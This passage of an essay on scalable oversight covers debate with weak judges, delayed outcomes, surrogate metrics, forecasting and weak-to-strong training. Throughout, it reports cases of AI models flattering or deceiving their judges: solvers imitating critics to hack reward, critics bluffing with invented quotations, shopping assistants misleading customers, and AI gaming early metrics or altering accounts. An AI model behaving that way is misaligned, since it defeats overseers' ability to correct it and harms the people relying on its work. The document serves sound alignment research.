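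Still, the explanation makes sense. A good critic produced evidence such as an input on which the program fails, or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule. A judge who could never have found that input can still run the program on it. In the three successful pairs, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. In the earlier shop example, approving scripts paid off only if the false positive rate was below 42%, so a drop of that size, from 48% to 40%, would turn a loss into a gain.

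*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which summarizes the same experiments, reports that judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who also read rebuttals. An overseer who isn't training the debaters may therefore need only one good critique.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using topics most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. For each topic they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and a participant chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

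Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. When several people read the same debate and then voted, with confident votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate before deciding didn't improve accuracy further.

The improvement is real, but 57.6% is still a low score when there are only two options. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterward. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about one time in eleven. The debate clearly corrected some people who had been misled by plausible false statements, but on this evidence a single participant's verdict is a poor training label. Confidence was somewhat useful for identifying correct verdicts. Among participants who read debates, either alone or before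 a group discussion, those who were at least 85% confident afterward were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of participants were that confident.

The AI judges' results varied widely. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so a debate could mainly give them reasons to doubt what they knew.

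The capability gap can also be too wide for debate to work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap, using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They took each model's general ability from a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. On that scale, a 400-point gap means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They had models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop or catch a stronger opponent.

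Oversight could proceed in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Based on these results, the estimated success rate of staged oversight across a 400-point gap is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting a hidden flaw in a program, and 9.4% for containing an AI in a simulated escape. All four rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate has the highest rate by a wide margin, but it still fails nearly half the time. Staging has a limited benefit because every stage has to succeed. Two stages that each work 72% of the time succeed together only 52% of the time.

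In the debate game, judges chose the right side more often when they were more capable, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This is encouraging, but the debaters had not been trained to win.

### Training the debaters

Experiments with untrained debaters provide little evidence about what happens when debaters are trained with rewards for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early test of this training, using the QuALITY stories. In 2026, researchers tried it with much stronger models, without assigning them sides.

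In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. In one version, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the other, a critic first argued that the answer was wrong, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver lost. A single model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

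Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

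Even so, the critic did not become honest. The team had told it to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them earned more reward, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

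In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind team contrasts with its own, the critic learned to condemn every answer in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. When the critic had the last word, it would first agree with the solution and then attack it once the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still improved, which is possible because a judge who rejects most right answers can reject wrong ones even more often.

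The DeepMind team also tried a weakened judge, which could not reason before deciding and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff and invented quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked them against the solution, but it was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge. So rebuttals, which made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, can matter when the critic is learning to win and the judge doesn't check.

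The team used gold labels to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. It made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic can therefore be excellent at classifying solutions and still teach an overseer little.

Preliminary runs in which a debate could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic, and some may have done worse. This is mild evidence that letting a judge decline doesn't always improve training. Runs in which the critic didn't learn alongside the solver had similar results, which led the team to conclude that training both is essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by selecting the best of many attempts and found that improving the critic added little, so it isn't yet clear how much the critic has to learn.

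Wells et al. and the DeepMind team both trained their models on mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the right one. The DeepMind team expects judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones in subjects where answers can't be checked this way.

### When the judge's errors are systematic

Debate gives a person a smaller question to judge, but people can be biased about small questions too. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five weak points in human supervision. Debate addresses one, limited expertise, fairly directly, but does much less about another, biased judgment that shifts with context. For example, if people tend to believe whichever side cites an official document, trained debaters will learn to narrow every dispute to a question about a document.

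Carro and colleagues discuss another paper by Voudouris, with Witte and Akata (2026), which shows that systematic errors by a judge can let a dishonest debater win and suggests using juries with varied members. Carro and colleagues' own experiments give some support for varied juries. When seven AI judges of different kinds discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all the judges were copies of one model, discussion did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it. In those panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Adding more copies didn't help either.

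Even a varied jury can share a blind spot. Most people would probably miss the same subtle flaw in a safety argument, especially if they wanted the conclusion to be true.

### Deciding whether to hold a debate

An overseer can test whether debate suits a type of question before relying on it. Experts mark a sample of the AI's answers, and the overseer grades the same sample with and without a critic. Debate is worth holding if the critic separates right answers from wrong ones better than the overseer can alone, and hearing the critic lowers the overseer's false positive rate enough to satisfy the approval rule. Elasky and colleagues propose a similar audit, which tests whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says.

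It also helps to read a few of the debates and see whether they end in a claim the judge can check. If the critic tells the shop owner that the customer script deletes people who share a name, the owner can run it and look at the list. If the critic says that the script stores passwords insecurely and the author denies it, the owner can only guess which AI sounds more like an expert. The owner should decline to judge that dispute unless the critic can demonstrate the weakness, say by recovering a password.

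If debate is used in training, the overseer should repeat the test on debates between the trained models, because both debaters will change. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic went from useful to abusive within a single run. The overseer should check both for critics that object to everything and for wrong answers that get through.

Debate will fail on some questions however good the critic is. If the critic is confident that an argument is wrong but can't say where, the judge has nothing to check and should give no verdict. Ruling for the argument's author because no flaw turned up would reward obfuscation. If no expert can answer a question yet, a debate's result can't be tested until the outcome is known.

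## What should an overseer do when the outcome comes later?

Suppose the shop owner asks an AI how to earn more from the customer list. The AI proposes emailing everyone a discount code each week and predicts that sales will rise by a fifth. The plan is clear and sounds expert, so the owner approves it that afternoon. Sales do rise for two months. By the end of the year, the regulars won't buy without a code, and the shop earns less than before.

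The fact that would settle the question didn't exist yet, so the owner wasn't missing a document, and more skill might not have helped. A grade given on the first afternoon is a forecast of the year's earnings, and the owner bases it mostly on what the AI wrote. The AI can therefore get a better grade by proposing a better plan or by making the owner more hopeful about a bad one. Training rewards both equally, and making the owner hopeful is usually easier.

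In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how far early ratings can diverge from outcomes. They trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers and rating the service. A customer's "true utility" was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought an item without the feature they needed, and up to 1, depending on the price, if they bought a suitable item. After training on ratings given right after the conversation, one assistant had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of its customers bought something unsuitable.

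### Waiting

The simplest remedy is to wait for the outcome before judging, and an overseer should usually do so when waiting does little harm. The owner could send the codes to a random half of the list and compare the two halves after a year. If the plan is bad, the shop loses some money on half its customers, but the owner learns something that rereading the plan could not have shown.

Waiting for outcomes is a much bigger problem when they are used to train a model. Carlsmith (2025), an essay on using AI for alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), points out that training on distant outcomes is slow and that such outcomes are scarce. If a model needs ten rounds of training and the results of each round take a year to arrive, training takes ten years. Outcomes are also noisy, so the owner would need nearly 400 trials of each type of plan to have a good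 chance of distinguishing one that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time.

An outcome is harder to fake than a good impression, but someone still has to measure it on a particular date. If the owner grades plans on profit after 12 months, training favors plans whose costs come after that date, such as selling gift cards that customers redeem the following spring. An AI that also keeps the shop's accounts could earn reward by changing the figures.

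### Can experience replace waiting?

A consultant who has watched hundreds of similar plans succeed or fail might be able to grade this one on the first day. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such judgments deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were good, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation has to offer cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the judge needs enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them.

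Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. In a long-running study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

A professional can be skilled at some tasks and unskilled at closely related ones. Financial analysts, for example, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while the feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." The consultant may have seen the first-month sales of 200 email campaigns but the full-year results of only ten, and would then be an expert only on first-month sales. A long delay before the outcome also takes away the practice that would make an early grade reliable.

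Feeling sure doesn't help much either. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain.

Training adds a problem that Kahneman and Klein didn't have to consider. Suppose the consultant has learned, correctly, that people's plans tend to succeed when they include detailed costings. An AI trained on the consultant's approval will learn to put detailed costings in every plan, and the consultant may not find out for a year that they no longer predict success.

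### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The simulator can run without access to the sales conversation, so that the assistant's claims can't make the forecast too optimistic.

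With this change, the assistant that had reached a true utility of −0.71 reached 0.18 instead, though its average rating was lower, at 0.41. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since true utility was still 0.12 when Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training.

They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Participants shopped for an item with a required feature and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their item had the feature. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

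| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who saw only the top row would have called the two assistants equally good. The early ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. The raters came from the same pool and had the same information, so the difference came from training, which can make early ratings informative about one model and useless about another.

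The shopping task, however, was easy to simulate. A table in the experiment recorded every product's features, so the simulated outcome only had to reveal hidden information that the table already contained. Simulating a year of the shop's trade would require real foresight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need something more elaborate.

They also prove that looking far enough ahead brings an evaluator's choices close to those of someone who sees everything that follows. The proof assumes that later consequences count for less. If each month counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, a simulation that covers $N$ months leaves out at most a share

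$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of everything that could be at stake. For $\gamma = 0.9$, two years of simulation leave out at most 7%. For $\gamma = 0.99$, they could leave out 78%. The guarantee is therefore weak for exactly the decisions whose late consequences matter most.

A trained model could also exploit the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, since the simulator's errors don't depend on what the AI tells the customer. That rules out flattery, but the AI's advice still affects what the customer does, and the simulator may mispredict the results of some actions. If it underestimates how quickly customers get used to discounts, training will favor discount plans, even if the AI describes them honestly.

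### Grading an early measure

Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients live, so they measure something earlier, such as whether a tumor shrinks. They call this a surrogate outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. In older records, where the late outcome is available, they estimate how it depends on the early measures $S$ and on people's starting characteristics $X$:

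$$\text{index}(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,],$$

where $Y$ is the late outcome. In a new experiment, where only the early measures are available, they calculate the index for everyone and compare the people who got the treatment with those who didn't.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, so once those and the starting characteristics are known, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help predict the late outcome. Smaller school classes might break this assumption by improving social skills that raise later earnings but don't show up in test scores. The method also assumes that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data, and that nothing hidden influenced who got the treatment.

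Estimating a long-term effect from early data can work very well. For a job-training program in Riverside, California, Athey and colleagues found that data from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. This estimate was more precise than the one from the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller.

Suppose the shop's records show that customers who come back within a month of an email spend $100 more over the year than those who don't. The owner starts rewarding an AI for first-month returns, and the AI learns to send a $10 coupon that expires in 30 days. For every 100 customers, 20 more come back, so the index predicts an extra $2,000. But these 20 would have bought the same things in the spring, so the shop has gained no sales and given away at least $200. Surrogacy fails even though every figure in the records is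 correct, because coming back early, which used to be a sign that a customer liked the shop, is now mostly a sign that the customer had a coupon.

Online platforms call this problem "metric gaming." *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from large platforms. One expert described how a team might find that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, then raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every 7 days.

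Even so, the experts agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve content quality. Facebook once weakened the quality rules in its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. The biggest effects came from switching off the rules against clickbait and pages built to show ads.

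The 95% figure comes from changes that product teams designed, which are closer to the natural distribution than to the induced one. Makers of clickbait have adapted to an early measure, clicks, and the effect of clickbait did reverse in the long run. An AI trained on an early measure is in much the same position as those makers, so reversals should be more common than the platforms' experience suggests.

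A broader index is harder to game than a single measure. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index soon matched the effect on 18-month revenue, while a policy that optimized revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat the status quo. But a language model can invent new ways to treat customers, while a targeting policy only chooses among existing ones.

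An overseer who trains an AI on an early measure should keep following some of the trained AI's outputs until the late outcome arrives, and stop using the measure if it fails to predict that outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate such a measure without at least some long experiments, so using one reduces the waiting but doesn't remove it.

### Forecasts that resolve soon

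The owner could also stop grading plans and reward the AI for accurate forecasts, including forecasts of what each plan would earn. A common way to score them is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

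which is lowest when $p = q$. Sounding confident gains the AI nothing, and no overseer has to judge its reasoning.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model this way on real-world events. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and it beat a model seven times its size. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained how the model searches for evidence. Its model practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5% of the cost.

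The main drawback is that only questions that are answered early provide much training. The owner has to hope that skill at forecasting next month carries over to forecasting next year, and the experience of human forecasters gives some reason to doubt that it does.

A model can also score well without forecasting well. Training on past events is quick, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that online search can leak the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using a live stream of questions about events that haven't happened yet, but the answers then take time to arrive.

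Another danger is that a forecast can cause the event it predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease. An AI that is rewarded for accurate forecasts and can act on the world could likewise make its forecasts come true, intentionally or not.

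Forecasts about plans have a further weakness, because the owner learns what a plan earns only by carrying it out. If the AI wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, the owner drops the plan and the AI is never penalized for the mistake. To prevent this, the owner would have to carry out a few plans chosen at random, including some that the AI predicts will fail.

### Outcomes that nobody will see

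The answer to a question about a dropped plan never becomes visible. Carlsmith describes whole fields like this, including philosophy and much thinking about the distant future, where people argue and reach a view but never see the answer. Some alignment research is similar, such as deciding which dangers to plan for. Carlsmith considers people's record of evaluating such work fairly weak because disagreements last so long.

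If the outcome will never be known, waiting won't help. An early measure won't help either, because nobody has records linking it to the outcome, and a forecast that never resolves can't be scored. An overseer who marks such a question "pending" has in practice dropped it, and should say so. If someone has to decide anyway, the overseer can offer an opinion but shouldn't let it be used as a training label.

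It can be hard to tell whether a question will never be checkable or just isn't checkable yet. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI were once purely theoretical and became testable as AI systems improved. So it makes sense to keep the AI's answers even when nobody can grade them, in case someone can later.

### When a wrong guess is catastrophic

Some outcomes would become visible only through a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer that uses AI systems to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. The true test would be to put the new system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. Nobody can safely run that test, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

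These substitutes are early measures in Athey and colleagues' sense, but there are no records of the late outcome. Athey and colleagues note that nobody can test the surrogacy assumption from the data unless the treatment and the late outcome are observed together. Relying on experiments with weaker models also means assuming that a more capable model will behave the same way, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on today's models may fail beyond human level. Training a model to do well on the substitutes doesn't solve these problems, because the training is only as good as the tests it relies on.

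Under the approval rule, if a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as a safe release does good, approving releases is worthwhile only if more than 99.99% of the approved ones are safe. To establish that from experience with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 comparable releases without a disaster.

An overseer who can't judge a release should decline, but declining helps only if the developer then delays the release. If the developer goes ahead unless someone objects, an overseer who gives no verdict has in effect approved the release.

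### Progress without foresight

One might object that this asks too much of overseers. Science has often advanced even though nobody could tell beforehand which ideas were right, because experiments eventually settled the question. Nineteenth-century physicists were wrong about the aether, but Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. On this view, overseers only need to let people and AI systems try many ideas and keep the ones that work, even if they can't recognize a good idea beforehand.

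Bowkis and colleagues accept this account of science, but add that it works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They object that a wrong safety assessment could do irreversible harm before anyone corrects it, whereas a wrong theory of light did no great harm while physicists believed it.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments that give feedback similar to that from experiments in biology. AI systems could run a great many of them, including experiments on how well different kinds of oversight work, and the results would help people evaluate the research that has no such feedback.

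Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to catch faults in programs. An overseer who can't tell whether it will work can decline to grade the idea, have someone plant faults in some harmless programs, and count how many the method catches. The result arrives within days, and a failure does little harm. Learning from outcomes works well under those conditions, and much safety research meets them. The decision to release a system that could cause a catastrophe does not meet them, no matter how many successful experiments come first.

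An overseer can sometimes avoid the wait by using research whose outcome is already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research projects that finished after the systems' training data ends. Because the results aren't in that data, the overseer can grade the AI's judgment today against an outcome that took years to appear. This works only if the AI can't look up the result, and it doesn't cover questions that nobody has answered yet.

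## What can a model learn from if unreliable grades are withheld?

Suppose the shop owner grades only the scripts whose results they can check by eye. The AI then gets feedback on perhaps a third of its work, and what it learns from those scripts may or may not carry over to the rest. Experiments in weak-to-strong training offer some evidence. In these experiments, a less knowledgeable model labels the training data for a more knowledgeable one, and researchers can see what changes when they leave some labels out.

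### Labels from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the method at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family. It has three steps.

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on questions with true answers, then have it label a fresh set of questions.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true answers, to find out how well it could have done.

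The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with true answers} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones. In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, so it gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over its teacher, a PGR of about 0.42. A student built on a weaker vision model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because it reached only 63.7% even with true labels. PGR therefore measures how much of a student's possible gain over its teacher the weak labels produce, and a high value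 doesn't mean the student is accurate.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal about most tasks before it sees any labels, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between their teacher's performance and what they could achieve with correct labels. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model does. This result is discouraging because, of the tasks tested, predicting preferences is the closest to an overseer's job.

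Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions by also rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method partly withholds labels, because a label counts for less when the student is confident that it is wrong.

### Equal error rates, different mistakes

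A teacher that is wrong 30% of the time might make its mistakes at random or make them all on one kind of question. Burns and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. For each set of questions they started with the true labels and flipped just enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. They did this in five ways, flipping the labels of:

- questions chosen at random
- the longest questions
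- the shortest questions
- the questions on which a strong model trained on true answers was least confident
- the questions that the same strong model got right with the most confidence

They then trained students on each set and on the real weak model's labels. Every set had the same number of wrong labels, but the PGR varied widely. Students given random errors often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the errors were all on the longest questions, students quickly learned to reproduce them. With the real weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then began to copy that model's mistakes.

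In a simpler experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher only some of the information available to the student, so the student could work out exactly what the teacher would say. The student did hardly better than the teacher. When it was trained on labels with random errors at the same rate, it did much better than those labels. When they added random errors to the predictable ones, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, and performed about as well as the original teacher.

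They also made copying trivial by adding the teacher's opinion to the end of every question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the reward for confident disagreement, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

An overseer therefore shouldn't decide which grades to withhold by error rate alone. A shop owner's careless grades on one kind of script may be more useful for training than grades on another kind that are wrong less often but always miss the same fault.

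The original results may also overstate how well a model would learn from human overseers. Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. Human mistakes could be easier to predict, since language models learn from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main ways their experiments differ from people supervising a more capable AI.

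Stopping training early helps, because students tend to learn the task before they learn the teacher's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment instead of the end raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. But finding that moment required true labels, which an overseer who needed the method wouldn't have.

### Replacing the label with the student's own answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) drop the teacher's label whenever the student can probably answer the question correctly. They have the student answer science exam questions with known answers, then train a classifier to predict which ones it gets right. On a new question, if the classifier gives at least an 80% chance that the student will be right, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise they train it on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels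 of similar questions.

They tested this on three sets of questions with a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion.

| | Science (SciQ) | Reading (BoolQ) | Common sense (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student, all weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Student, true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
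| PGR, all weak labels | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| PGR, selective labels | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The method helped on all three, and also with a much weaker teacher, GPT-2. Only part of the improvement comes from choosing labels. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student without using it to choose labels, the PGR was already 64%, 33% and 30%. The full method scored 6 to 15 points higher.

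The classifier also has to work on questions unlike the ones it trained on. A common measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a question the student can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, so guessing gives 50%. After training on the science exams, the classifier scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on the other two sets in the table. On grade-school math problems it scored 48%, no better than guessing, although Lang and colleagues count math among the subjects their classifier generalizes to. Training directly on math problems raised the math score to 69%.

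This method also differs from withholding unreliable grades in that it doesn't check whether the teacher's label is reliable. It discards labels where the student can do without them and keeps them where the student doesn't know the answer, even if the teacher doesn't know either. When it discards a label, the student in effect grades its own work. That seems reasonable here because nobody had trained the student to please a grader, but it would be riskier with a model that had learned to give answers its overseer likes. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model might deceive a weak one, and that their classifier may not work in that case.

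### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small neural network, the trust function, to estimate whether a teacher's label is correct, a question that Lang and colleagues leave out. The network takes as input the teacher's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, from the point when the teacher finishes its answer. These may contain signs of a mistake that don't show in the answer itself.

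The trust function is trained on questions with known answers, where each of the teacher's labels can be marked right or wrong. It then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. For comparison, other students train on the same number of either randomly chosen labels from the teacher or true labels.

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
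|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition math | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

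The top row is the strongest evidence for withholding labels. Randomly chosen labels from a teacher far weaker than the student barely helped, but the trusted ones brought the student within 0.3 points of training on true labels. In math, randomly chosen labels had already closed most of the gap, so selecting the trusted ones added little. In the last row, trusted labels still left the student 13 points short.

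The larger Qwen3 student did better on chess when trained on trusted labels than on true ones, partly because the puzzle collection accepts only one best move and some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were as good or better. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the 4.7% of trusted labels that the collection counted as wrong, the student's score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the trust function selected. It tended to select easier ones, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the advantage, since randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

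A trust function doesn't need many labeled questions, but they have to be in the same format as the new questions. On chess puzzles, 1,000 were enough to train a usable one. A trust function trained on multiple-choice questions scored 92% AUROC on other multiple-choice sets, while one trained on chess puzzles scored only 56% on the multiple-choice sets. An overseer who learned which grades to trust on customer scripts couldn't assume that the same signs work for legal contracts.

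The number of labels to keep is another problem. In their main general-knowledge and math experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used true answers to set it, though not to choose which labels to keep. They also describe a method that needs only a small sample of expert-marked labels. If $n$ labels in the sample score above some threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

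$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For example, if experts check 500 labels above the threshold and find 20 wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 9.5%, which is the observed 4% plus a margin of 5.5%. In a test that aimed for at most 10% wrong labels, the method kept only 16% of the labels. The limit strictly applies to a threshold chosen in advance, so trying many thresholds and picking the one that keeps the most labels weakens it. It also assumes that the labels the experts check resemble the ones the student will train on.

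Nobody can read a human grader's activations in this way. The obvious substitute is the grader's confidence, but confidence was much less useful for AI teachers. In the top row, choosing the labels the teacher was most confident about gave 75.1%, hardly better than choosing at random.

### How much of this survives outside the laboratory?

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on a test that is harder for these methods, predicting which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including one that trains only on labels the teacher is confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored each label by how well it fit the student's internal representation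 of the questions and discarded the lower-scoring half, reached 0.75.

A PGR of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if an overseer could rely on it. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, which requires the true answers. When the team tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents' methods seem to depend on features of the data and models they were developed on. An overseer without true answers couldn't repeat the search that found these methods, and would have trouble noticing if they stopped working.

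A more basic gap is that none of these experiments used questions or answers chosen to exploit the teacher's weaknesses. The questions came from existing collections, and the teacher finished labeling them before the student trained on the labels. Even in the math runs of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning, the student was rewarded for matching an answer the teacher had already given, so it could copy the teacher's mistakes but couldn't lead the teacher to make new ones.

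An overseer who grades an AI's outputs during training instead sees the induced distribution, where errors they can't detect may become more common. A trust function also has false positives, so one that filtered out nearly all of a teacher's ordinary mistakes might still let through an output that training had shaped to pass both it and the overseer. None of these experiments tests this. Burns and colleagues list a related question for future work: whether a reward model trained on weak labels stays accurate once another model trains against it.

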